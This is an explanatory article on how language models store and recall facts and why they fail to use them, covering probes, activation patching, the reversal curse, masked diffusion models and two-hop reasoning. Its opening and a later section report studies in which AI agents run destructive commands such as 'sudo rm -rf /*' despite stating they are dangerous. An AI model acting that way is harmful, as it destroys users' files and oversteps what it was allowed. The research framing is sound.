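# Why language models fail to bring stored knowledge to bear on their own behaviour

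## How a language model stores, recalls and uses a fact

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a vast body of writing. The weights then store many facts, such as politicians' birthdays or what a computer command does. These facts are called stored knowledge, to distinguish them from text that a user puts in the prompt. A model can store a fact, and even state it correctly when asked, yet still write or act as if the fact were missing.

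On a Linux machine, the command "sudo rm -rf /*" deletes every file it can reach. Language models generally say it is dangerous when a user asks. Yet *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the same models often carry out risky actions of this sort when they work as agents, using tools over several steps. Finding the step at which the knowledge is lost requires a rough account of how a model stores, recalls and uses a fact.

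### One forward pass

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

Every layer makes two additions to the vector at each position:

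$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information only from the current and earlier positions in the text. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the feed-forward block (called the "MLP" in technical papers), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. This complete run, called a forward pass, yields a single token, which the model appends to the text before running again.

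Each pass can use only the weights and the text so far. If a model called the deletion command dangerous in a conversation yesterday, that judgment has no effect on today's task unless someone pastes it into the prompt. Otherwise, the passes that write the command have to retrieve the fact from the weights again.

Much of that retrieval seems to happen in the feed-forward blocks. Researchers often describe a block as a key-value memory, in which one weight matrix responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and another outputs the information associated with that pattern. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that activates an "in San Francisco" feature through one large weight. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the studies that probe and edit these blocks and says there is strong evidence that the blocks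 store facts. The one-weight picture is a simplification. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) acknowledges about its own diagram.

### Reading and changing activations

Most of what follows rests on three techniques. The first is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. For instance, researchers could record activations while a model processes destructive and harmless commands, then train a probe to tell the two apart. Success would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer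 in the activations. Probes can also rely on superficial features of their training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests in the model Gemma-3-27B scored 100% on data like its training set but 16.5% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

The logit lens takes the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, applies it to a middle layer, and lists the top-ranked tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, gives "France" first and "Paris" third. The result is approximate, because later layers may overwrite what it shows and the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token. The method barely works on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found nothing interpretable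 before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B with the plain lens, while a trained version succeeded.

Activation patching changes the computation instead of just reading it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. When Lincroft and colleagues copied the "Tower" activation into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the completion changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so that activation was enough to produce the new answer in that context. A patch that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because the model may be able to produce the same output in another way.

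### From the subject to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues began the modern account of factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's vectors, and a third time with the same noise but one activation restored to its clean value. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last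 token, and they used this idea to build a method for rewriting individual facts.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then worked out the order of the steps by which a model recalls a fact. For both GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, they used about 1,200 facts that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

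The process begins at the last token of "Beats Music". Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the model has no information yet about which fact the sentence will need. The early feed-forward blocks still add many attributes of the subject at this position. The logit lens decoded the vector for "Iron Man" into tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at this position were related to the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward blocks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

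Next, information from "is owned by" travels to the last position in the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. Attention in the upper layers then carries the matching attribute from the subject to that position. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, but at earlier layers, which showed that the relation information arrives first. In the final step, attention selects the attribute from many candidates. Just before this step, the correct attribute ranked around 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector suggested. Attention ranked it first in at least one layer for 68% of the prompts.

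Later studies suggest that recall is more complicated. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that the model Pythia-2.8B reaches an answer by adding up several contributions, most of which could not produce it alone. Some attention heads (the parallel units within attention) raise the scores of the subject's attributes whatever the prompt asks for, so "Michael Jordan is from the country of" still raises the score of "basketball". Others raise the scores of country names in general, largely regardless of the subject. The right answer gets the highest score because several of these contributions increase it.

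There is less support for the idea that each fact is stored in one specific place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited them at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention contributes more to recall than the feed-forward blocks do in Qwen models, the reverse of the pattern in GPT models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right attribute. The sets usually had gaps, and most facts had at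 least one backup set, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses.

The broad account, that a model gathers a subject's attributes at the subject's tokens and attention later retrieves one of them, has held up better than any claim about where a particular fact is stored. But the evidence for it comes from short prompts with one-word answers, so applying it to a command in the middle of a long task is an extrapolation.

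### Four things that "the model knows it" can mean

When people report that a model knows the deletion command is dangerous, they may have any of four conditions in mind.

| Condition | Test that establishes it | The deletion command |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The model completes a passage like those in its training data | It correctly continues a Linux guide's warning about the command |
| Readable by a probe | A classifier extracts the fact from activations, including on unfamiliar examples | A probe separates destructive commands from harmless ones |
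| Stated when asked (retrievable knowledge) | The model answers direct questions, in more than one wording | It answers that the command is dangerous |
| Used unprompted | An answer or action reflects the fact although the prompt does not raise it | It avoids the command while freeing up disk space |

A model that has stored a fact may fail to recall it, or may recall it and still not use it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) provides the cleanest evidence on storage. When an ordinary model answers a question correctly, nobody can be sure whether it learned the answer from a biography or from a near-identical question elsewhere in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography for each person and trained small models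 from scratch on these texts. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Even that average owes a lot to birth dates, which always came straight after the name and reached 33%. A 682-million-parameter model, more than five times larger than the basic one, did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies. What did help was variety in the biographies themselves:

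| Biographies per person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Probes showed why. In the model that had seen one fixed biography per person, a probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the token immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The weights had tied the employer to all the text before it, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person. A question supplies only the name, so the early layers can add little at the name's last token. In the model that had seen five varied biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position tested, before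 any attribute had appeared. A model can therefore store a fact in its weights without a probe being able to detect it at the point where the model needs it to answer a question.

Two further results suggest that training can teach a model to store facts in usable form in general. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried adding a second group of 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although its biographies had not changed. Replacing the celebrities with general text from Wikipedia and books did not produce this gain, so the varied material apparently has to resemble the facts being learned. These experiments used small models and artificial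 people, but Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with a billion parameters and 20 million people.

The next gap is between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe to score candidate answers using the models' activations. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B put most of its probability on BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, while the probe gave "Volvo Buses" the top score. The probe had the easier job because it was given the right answer to score, while the model had to produce it. That difference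 is a reason not to treat a good probe result as a forecast of what a model will write.

Larger and newer models store far more facts, but they do not state all of them when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models when the work began, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning (intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer), they failed to state 26% to 34% of them on request. This test was strict because the model had to answer four questions about each fact, two of which ran in the opposite direction to the source text. Models are known to be weak at such reversed questions, a problem called the reversal curse.

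Models also have more trouble recalling obscure facts, even when they have stored them. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Of the facts it stored, it stated 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Based on the biography experiments, a plausible reason is that popular facts appear online in many wordings and orders, while obscure ones may appear in only a few. Making a model larger does not by itself close this gap. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that were not stored from 85% to 23%, but a growing share of the remaining errors came from facts that the model had stored but could not state.

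The deletion command goes wrong at the step from stating a fact to using it. Asking whether the command is dangerous makes recall easier, because the word "dangerous" directs attention to one attribute of the command. An agent asked to free up space on a nearly full disk gets no such help. It has to produce the next piece of a command, and many attributes of "rm" are relevant to that, including the fact that it frees space very effectively. If the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues applies to such cases, the association with danger might still reach the last position but be outweighed.

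It is therefore harder to test whether a model uses a fact than whether it can state it. The prompt must not mention the danger, because that would amount to asking the model about it. A single safe action is also weak evidence, since an agent may pick a harmless command for reasons unrelated to risk. Better evidence would come from pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a command does damage, if the agent runs the command when it is harmless and holds back when it is not.

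## Facts learned in one direction and missing in the other

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when researchers asked it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name him. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model that learns "A is B" from its training data does not automatically learn to answer questions that go from B to A. It is the simplest case of a fact that a model can state but still fail to use, since the two questions are about the same fact and differ only in which person they name.

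### The first experiments

Berglund and colleagues needed facts that could not have been in any model's training data, so they had GPT-4 invent celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it about the facts in new wordings.

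When the question followed the training order, the model got 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first facts right. In the opposite order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

Even the model's probabilities showed no sign of the reversed fact. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way, as did Llama-7B and a model trained on 40,000 examples instead of 3,000. Berglund and colleagues also added celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping that the model would learn the pattern, but this did not help. Models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem is retrieving it from the weights.

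In the celebrity test on real people, GPT-4 identified the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. But Llama-1 models without such training showed the same gap.

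### Newer models

Whether models from 2025 and 2026 still show the effect depends on how their training text presents a fact. Well-known facts usually appear in both orders somewhere in that text, and for these the gap is now modest. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of the 13 models did worse on questions that reversed the article's order. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it was reversed. Written reasoning narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2.

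Language models still usually fail to recall a fact in reverse when training presents it in only one order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning-oriented model, on pairs of parents and children in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. The model scored 99% to 100% in the trained order and 1% to 3% in reverse. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

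Which direction works seems to depend on whom people write about. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, compared sentences that begin with the child ("Paulina Rubio's parent is") with sentences that begin with the parent. Models judged family ties better in sentences that began with the child when the child had a Wikipedia article. For 1,024 facts in which only the parent had an article, models did better when the sentence began with the parent. Seo and Lim suggest that text about a notable person usually makes that person the subject of the sentence. This would explain the Tom Cruise example, though notability may not be the whole cause, because the two sets of facts also differed in era and kinds of names.

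Models can often recognise an answer that they fail to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for models than direct ones, and concluded that models hold the association in both directions. But a model could also answer these questions by starting from each option in the prompt and checking it in the direction it learned. Seo and Lim turned this kind of check into a method. Asked for a child of the actress Susana Dosamantes, their models favoured Diego Luna over her daughter, Paulina Rubio. When the models instead scored "Dosamantes" as the continuation of "Paulina Rubio's parent is", and did the same for every other candidate, Rubio came first. Across 512 parents, each with a list of 64 names, this procedure picked a true child 87.9% of the time. A smaller model trained on those picks then answered 85% of the same reversed questions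 by itself. But the procedure needs a list of candidates, which a model answering an open question does not have.

### Why next-token training works in one direction

When a model trains on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob", it predicts "Bob" from the words before it, and training adjusts the weights that turn "Alice" and "husband" into "Bob". The model doesn't have to predict "Alice" from "Bob", because "Alice" comes earlier in the sentence, so this step does not strengthen a path from "Bob" to "Alice". Recall normally depends on early layers adding a subject's attributes at the subject's last token, and this sentence does not train them to add "Alice" at "Bob". Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" because it does not depend on questions that might later start from Bob.

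Jeon and colleagues prove that a one-layer model whose weights all start at zero learns "A B" without learning the reverse. As training on "A B" continues, the probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at that of a random guess among all tokens.

That proof has no relation words, so it leaves open whether a model that understood "husband" and "wife" as opposites would escape the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that it would not. In the paper's one-layer model, a prompt consists of a person and a relation. A weight matrix turns each into scores for every possible answer, and the model averages the two sets of scores. The paper represents "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", so the model does not have to learn that they are inverses.

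Many matrices would fit the training facts. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and stays small when the matrix repeats a few simple patterns. For two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, their solution works out as follows, with every number multiplied by 12 to remove the fractions:

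| Score for | Alice in prompt | Carol in prompt | Bob in prompt | Dan in prompt | "husband" in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Adding the "Alice" and "husband" columns identifies Alice's husband, because Bob gets 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else gets −3. Adding ranks the answers in the same order as averaging. Subtracting the "husband" column from the "Bob" column should identify Bob's wife, but Alice and Carol both get 2, while Bob and Dan get −2. The scores correctly rank the wives above the husbands but don't show which wife is Bob's.

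The tie comes from the four zeros where the columns for Bob and Dan meet the rows for Alice and Carol. Those cells would store the reverse facts, but training left them at zero because neither husband ever appeared in a prompt. The theorem extends this result to any set of two or more couples, provided that attention weighs the two words equally and the problem has a single best solution. When Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer model on ten couples, its weights matched the prediction.

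### The identity bridge

Their remedy adds sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Each person in a prompt must now raise their own score as well. One matrix that meets all the requirements, which Ma and colleagues use as a benchmark in their proof, looks like this for the same two couples:

| Score for | Alice in prompt | Carol in prompt | Bob in prompt | Dan in prompt | "husband" in prompt |
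|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting "husband" from "Bob" now gives Alice 1, Carol 0, Bob 0 and Dan −1, so Alice has the highest score. Training may not produce this exact matrix, but the theorem guarantees that the correct wife scores highest in the best solution.

The preference for a small nuclear norm does the work. In each block of the table, consider how much more a person's column adds to the right candidate than to the wrong one. The training sentences require a lead of at least 1 from Alice to herself, from Alice to Bob, and from Bob to himself. No sentence fixes the lead from Bob to Alice, which is the top-right number here:

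$$\left\|\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right\|_{*}=\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24 \qquad \left\|\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\right\|_{*}=2$$

Filling the gap with a 1 makes the two rows identical and lowers the norm, so gradient descent favors storing the reverse fact even though no sentence contains it.

In a real language model the effect is partial and rather fragile. Ma and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples and raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to about 50%. To do this, they had to repeat each forward fact six times and write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which comes closer to stating the reverse fact because it leads from "wife" to "Alice", though never from the husband's name. The plainer "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model often learned to copy instead, naming the husband as his own wife.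 Accuracy also depended on name length, nearing 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and falling to 10% for three-token names.

Seo and Lim tested identity-bridge data on facts about real parents and children, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The model correctly answered 1.3% of the reversed questions, no better than the 2.0% it answered without the extra data. An older, cruder remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, the second time with the words in reverse order but names left intact. They reported far better results on reversal tests for the same amount of computation.

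### Word order and the meaning of relations

The theorem assumes that the model has already learned how inverse relations work, but a real model might not have. If a model trained on "A is the father of B" cannot answer "Whose son is B?", it may not have learned how "father" relates to "son", or it may be unable to retrieve A from B, however the question is worded.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two possibilities by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. For most families, the training text stated both sides of each relation, so the models could learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. For 500 test families, the text stated only one side, such as "A is the father of B". Answering "Who is the son of A?" then requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B, and with suitable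 amounts of training the models answered such questions with over 95% accuracy. Accuracy was far lower on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which keep the stated relation and only change the order.

A second check used friendship, which is symmetric and so has no inverse word to misunderstand. Reversing the questions still hurt performance as much for friends as for fathers and sons. For people's jobs, the training text included both "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef", and the models answered almost equally well in either direction.

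These results suggest that word order is the cause, at least for small models trained on templated text. Zhu and colleagues also ran a pretrained GPT-2 on the inverse-relation task, but only with the facts in the prompt, so they did not test whether it could recall stored facts in reverse. Their result for jobs fits with Berglund and colleagues' finding that showing their models other facts in both orders did not help. Models seem to need training on each fact in both orders.

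### Training that hides words

A model can learn a fact in both directions from a single sentence if training hides words at random and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. With "Alice" hidden in "Alice's husband is Bob", the model must predict Alice from Bob. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported early evidence that the training objective matters. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

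Masked diffusion language models take this approach further and generate whole texts from blanks, filling them in over several rounds. Jeon and colleagues finetuned two of these models and several next-token models on facts stated in one order. The figures below give accuracy in the trained order, then in reverse. T-REx is a collection of facts on many topics.

| Model | Parent to child | T-REx |
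|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 76.7% / 48.3% | 92.3% / 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (masked diffusion) | 62.0% / 50.0% | 83.0% / 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B (next-token) | 89.9% / 0.5% | 89.8% / 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B (next-token) | 99.0% / 3.0% | 100% / 0.0% |

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that these models need practice producing the source, the entity that a reversed question asks for, and that seeing the words on both sides of a blank is not enough. They finetuned BERT, an older fill-in-the-blank model, and Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model that received each sentence first with blanks and then in full. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT reached 86.4% accuracy and Gemma reached 45.0%. The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the source, though they still hid the relation and the other entity.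 Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test.

Even when a model could recall a fact in both directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues found little evidence that the two directions shared one stored fact. Just before the model answered, its activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. They also trained a probe to tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to another fact. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish the reverse from an unrelated fact, and in BERT it confused the reverse mainly with other facts about the same source. Both models therefore seem to store each direction separately, though the probe could detect only linear relationships and might have missed a more complicated link.

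Jeon and colleagues' theory is compatible with this. In their one-layer masked model, a word $B$ at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of answer $A$ at blank $i$. The weight $Y_{A,B}$ expresses how strongly $B$ supports $A$, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank pays to $B$. Filling in "[blank] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$. The reversed question "B is [blank]" draws on the same weight, because most current models let word position affect the attention term and not the content it retrieves. Next-token training on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$ instead, which is a different number.

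Experiments that change how the model represents position support this account. On sequences of ten tokens, a one-layer masked model scored 11.5% in reverse when it mixed position into the content. It scored 43.1% with RoPE, the most common scheme today, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance term to attention. A next-token model of similar size scored zero.

Masked diffusion reduces the problem without removing it. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, on sentences of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, but scored only 46.7% on the reversed question "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% on another, "Whose parent is B?". It also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which runs in the trained direction, so unfamiliar wording accounts for some of the loss. Hiding whole names at once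 and adding some reversed facts raised the two reversed scores by only 1 to 3 points.

Seo and Lim report a worse result for a Qwen model that they converted to masked diffusion and trained with random masking on facts about real parents and children. It answered 1.8% of the reversed questions correctly. The converted model may have kept a left-to-right bias, but that can't fully explain the result, because Jeon and colleagues suspect Dream of the same bias and it reached 50% on a similar task.

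### When "B is A" does not follow

Reversing a true sentence often produces a false one, such as "every mammal is a dog" from "every dog is a mammal". A model that stored the reverse of everything it read would learn many falsehoods, so some bias against reversing is sensible. Jeon and colleagues make the same point and restrict the term to cases where the learned fact implies an answer to the reversed question, such as "Who is Bob's wife?"

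The main experiments stay within that limit. Berglund and colleagues invented descriptions that were each meant to fit one person, Ma and colleagues used couples, who match one to one, and Seo and Lim count any true child of the parent as a correct answer. A subtler form of the objection is that language models learn what people write, and people seldom write sentences that start from Mary Lee Pfeiffer. That may explain why the right answer has a low probability, but not why, in the invented cases, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Writers who state a fact in one order are at least somewhat more likely to state it in the other, so the right name should have been at least somewhat more probable.

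### Rules that a situation does not call up

Of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, the third comes closest to testing behaviour. They trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions, each tying a question to a fixed answer. One set used the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the models also saw the question followed by its answer. On the remaining pairs, models trained on the first form gave the right answer over 80% of the time, while those trained on the second did so less than 7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to chance. Both forms meant the same thing, but the models followed the instructions only when the question came before the answer in the training text.

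Safety rules are often stated with their name first in training text, as in "The principle of least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs." A model trained on such sentences can define the principle on request. But an agent about to run a script with administrator rights is given only the situation, and if the rule behaves like the facts above, the situation may not lead the model to recall it. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested a safety rule in an agent. Widely discussed rules also appear in incident reports and advice that start from the situation, so a modest gap like GPT-5's is a better guide for them than the zeros. A company's own rule, stated once in a policy document, is closer to the facts about invented celebrities.

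The deletion command raises a related difficulty, also untested here. Warnings tend to start with the command, which isn't in an agent's text until the agent has written it. Someone training a model on such rules could reasonably copy what worked for the job facts and state each rule in both directions, with at least one version that starts with the task.

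## Two known facts that the model does not combine: the measurements

The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts: Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, and Spielberg was born in 1946. Researchers call each required fact a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Spielberg, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links the two facts. A model can split the problem into two ordinary questions by first writing "The director is Steven Spielberg." If it must give the year at once, it has to combine the facts inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

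Models often fail to combine two facts even when they can state both and neither needs reversing. How often they fail depends heavily on the test, and published scores on two-hop questions range from chance to 100%.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure in 2023. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly:

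$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both facts known, two-hop answer wrong}}{\text{both facts known}}$$

Suppose a test has 500 two-hop questions and a model can answer both underlying questions for 400 of them. If it gets 144 of those 400 two-hop questions wrong, the gap is 144/400, or 36%. The calculation excludes the other 100 because the model lacks at least one of the facts they need, so a wrong answer there isn't evidence about its ability to combine facts.

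Later studies have found gaps of very different sizes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews them and notes that the failures vary so much between subjects and settings that it is unclear whether models combine facts robustly.

### Right answers that need no combining

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. Many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" by associating the song with her, without ever retrieving John Lennon. A model can also guess correctly. If a question asks for a country's official language, "English" will be right fairly often. Both shortcuts raise the score and make the gap look smaller than it is.

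Removing part of a question can show whether a model is able to answer it without combining the two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested 19 models on real-world facts. They also asked versions of the questions that left out either the starting item or its relation to the bridge, the item that links the two facts. If a model still answered correctly, they discarded the question for that model.

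A stricter filter searches large collections of training text for documents that mention both the starting item and the answer, and drops any question for which it finds one. Researchers who applied such a filter in 2024, along with checks for easy guesses, found that how often models combined the facts depended on the type of bridge. The best models of the time combined about 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born. Balesni and colleagues point out that searching all of a model's training data is notoriously difficult, so some memorised answers may still get through.

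### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 693 chains, each linking a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people.

For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two single facts and also the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, always in separate documents. Every question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples. The test was to name the spouse's birth city for the person in each of the 243 chains.

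All four models recalled the single facts. They answered the two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, but scored at chance when they couldn't. For the two open models, the researchers could also inspect the loss, which is lower when a model assigns an answer a higher probability. Throughout training, the loss was about the same for the correct city as for a city taken at random from the other test answers. The models hadn't learned to make the right answer even slightly more probable, and Berglund and colleagues found the same for reversed facts.

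The open models could only output valid answers, so they couldn't lose points by writing something irrelevant. A response that named the spouse before giving the city did not count, because that would have been written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the two facts into suitable layers of the network and training the model to represent the spouse internally, but neither helped.

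When they put both facts in the same training document, with the birth city straight after the marriage, Llama 3 8B did answer some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. It performed about as well when a few sentences about the couple's height and hobbies separated the facts. Accuracy fell as facts about other couples came between them, and with ten other couples it was back at chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than for random answers.

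The same-document result may not show that the model combines facts. A document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach a model to predict Showing from Russ directly, without Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the improvement. They also tested Llama 3 8B without finetuning, by listing the facts for the target chain and ten others in the prompt in random order. It answered some of these questions correctly too, but it only had to read the facts, not recall them.

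The clearest success came from mixing invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues made 17 small datasets that each linked about 20 fictional people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on only these invented facts, relying on it to already know the real ones, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. Then they asked it questions such as "Who created Nadia's favourite programming language?"

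The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. No text had linked Nadia to Odersky, so it must have combined the facts at least some of the time. The 20% understates its ability to combine facts, because it was missing roughly a third of the real ones. Dividing 20 by 65 suggests that it combined roughly 31% of the pairs it knew, a gap of about 69%. This is only an estimate, since both figures are averages over many kinds of question and some correct answers may have been guesses.

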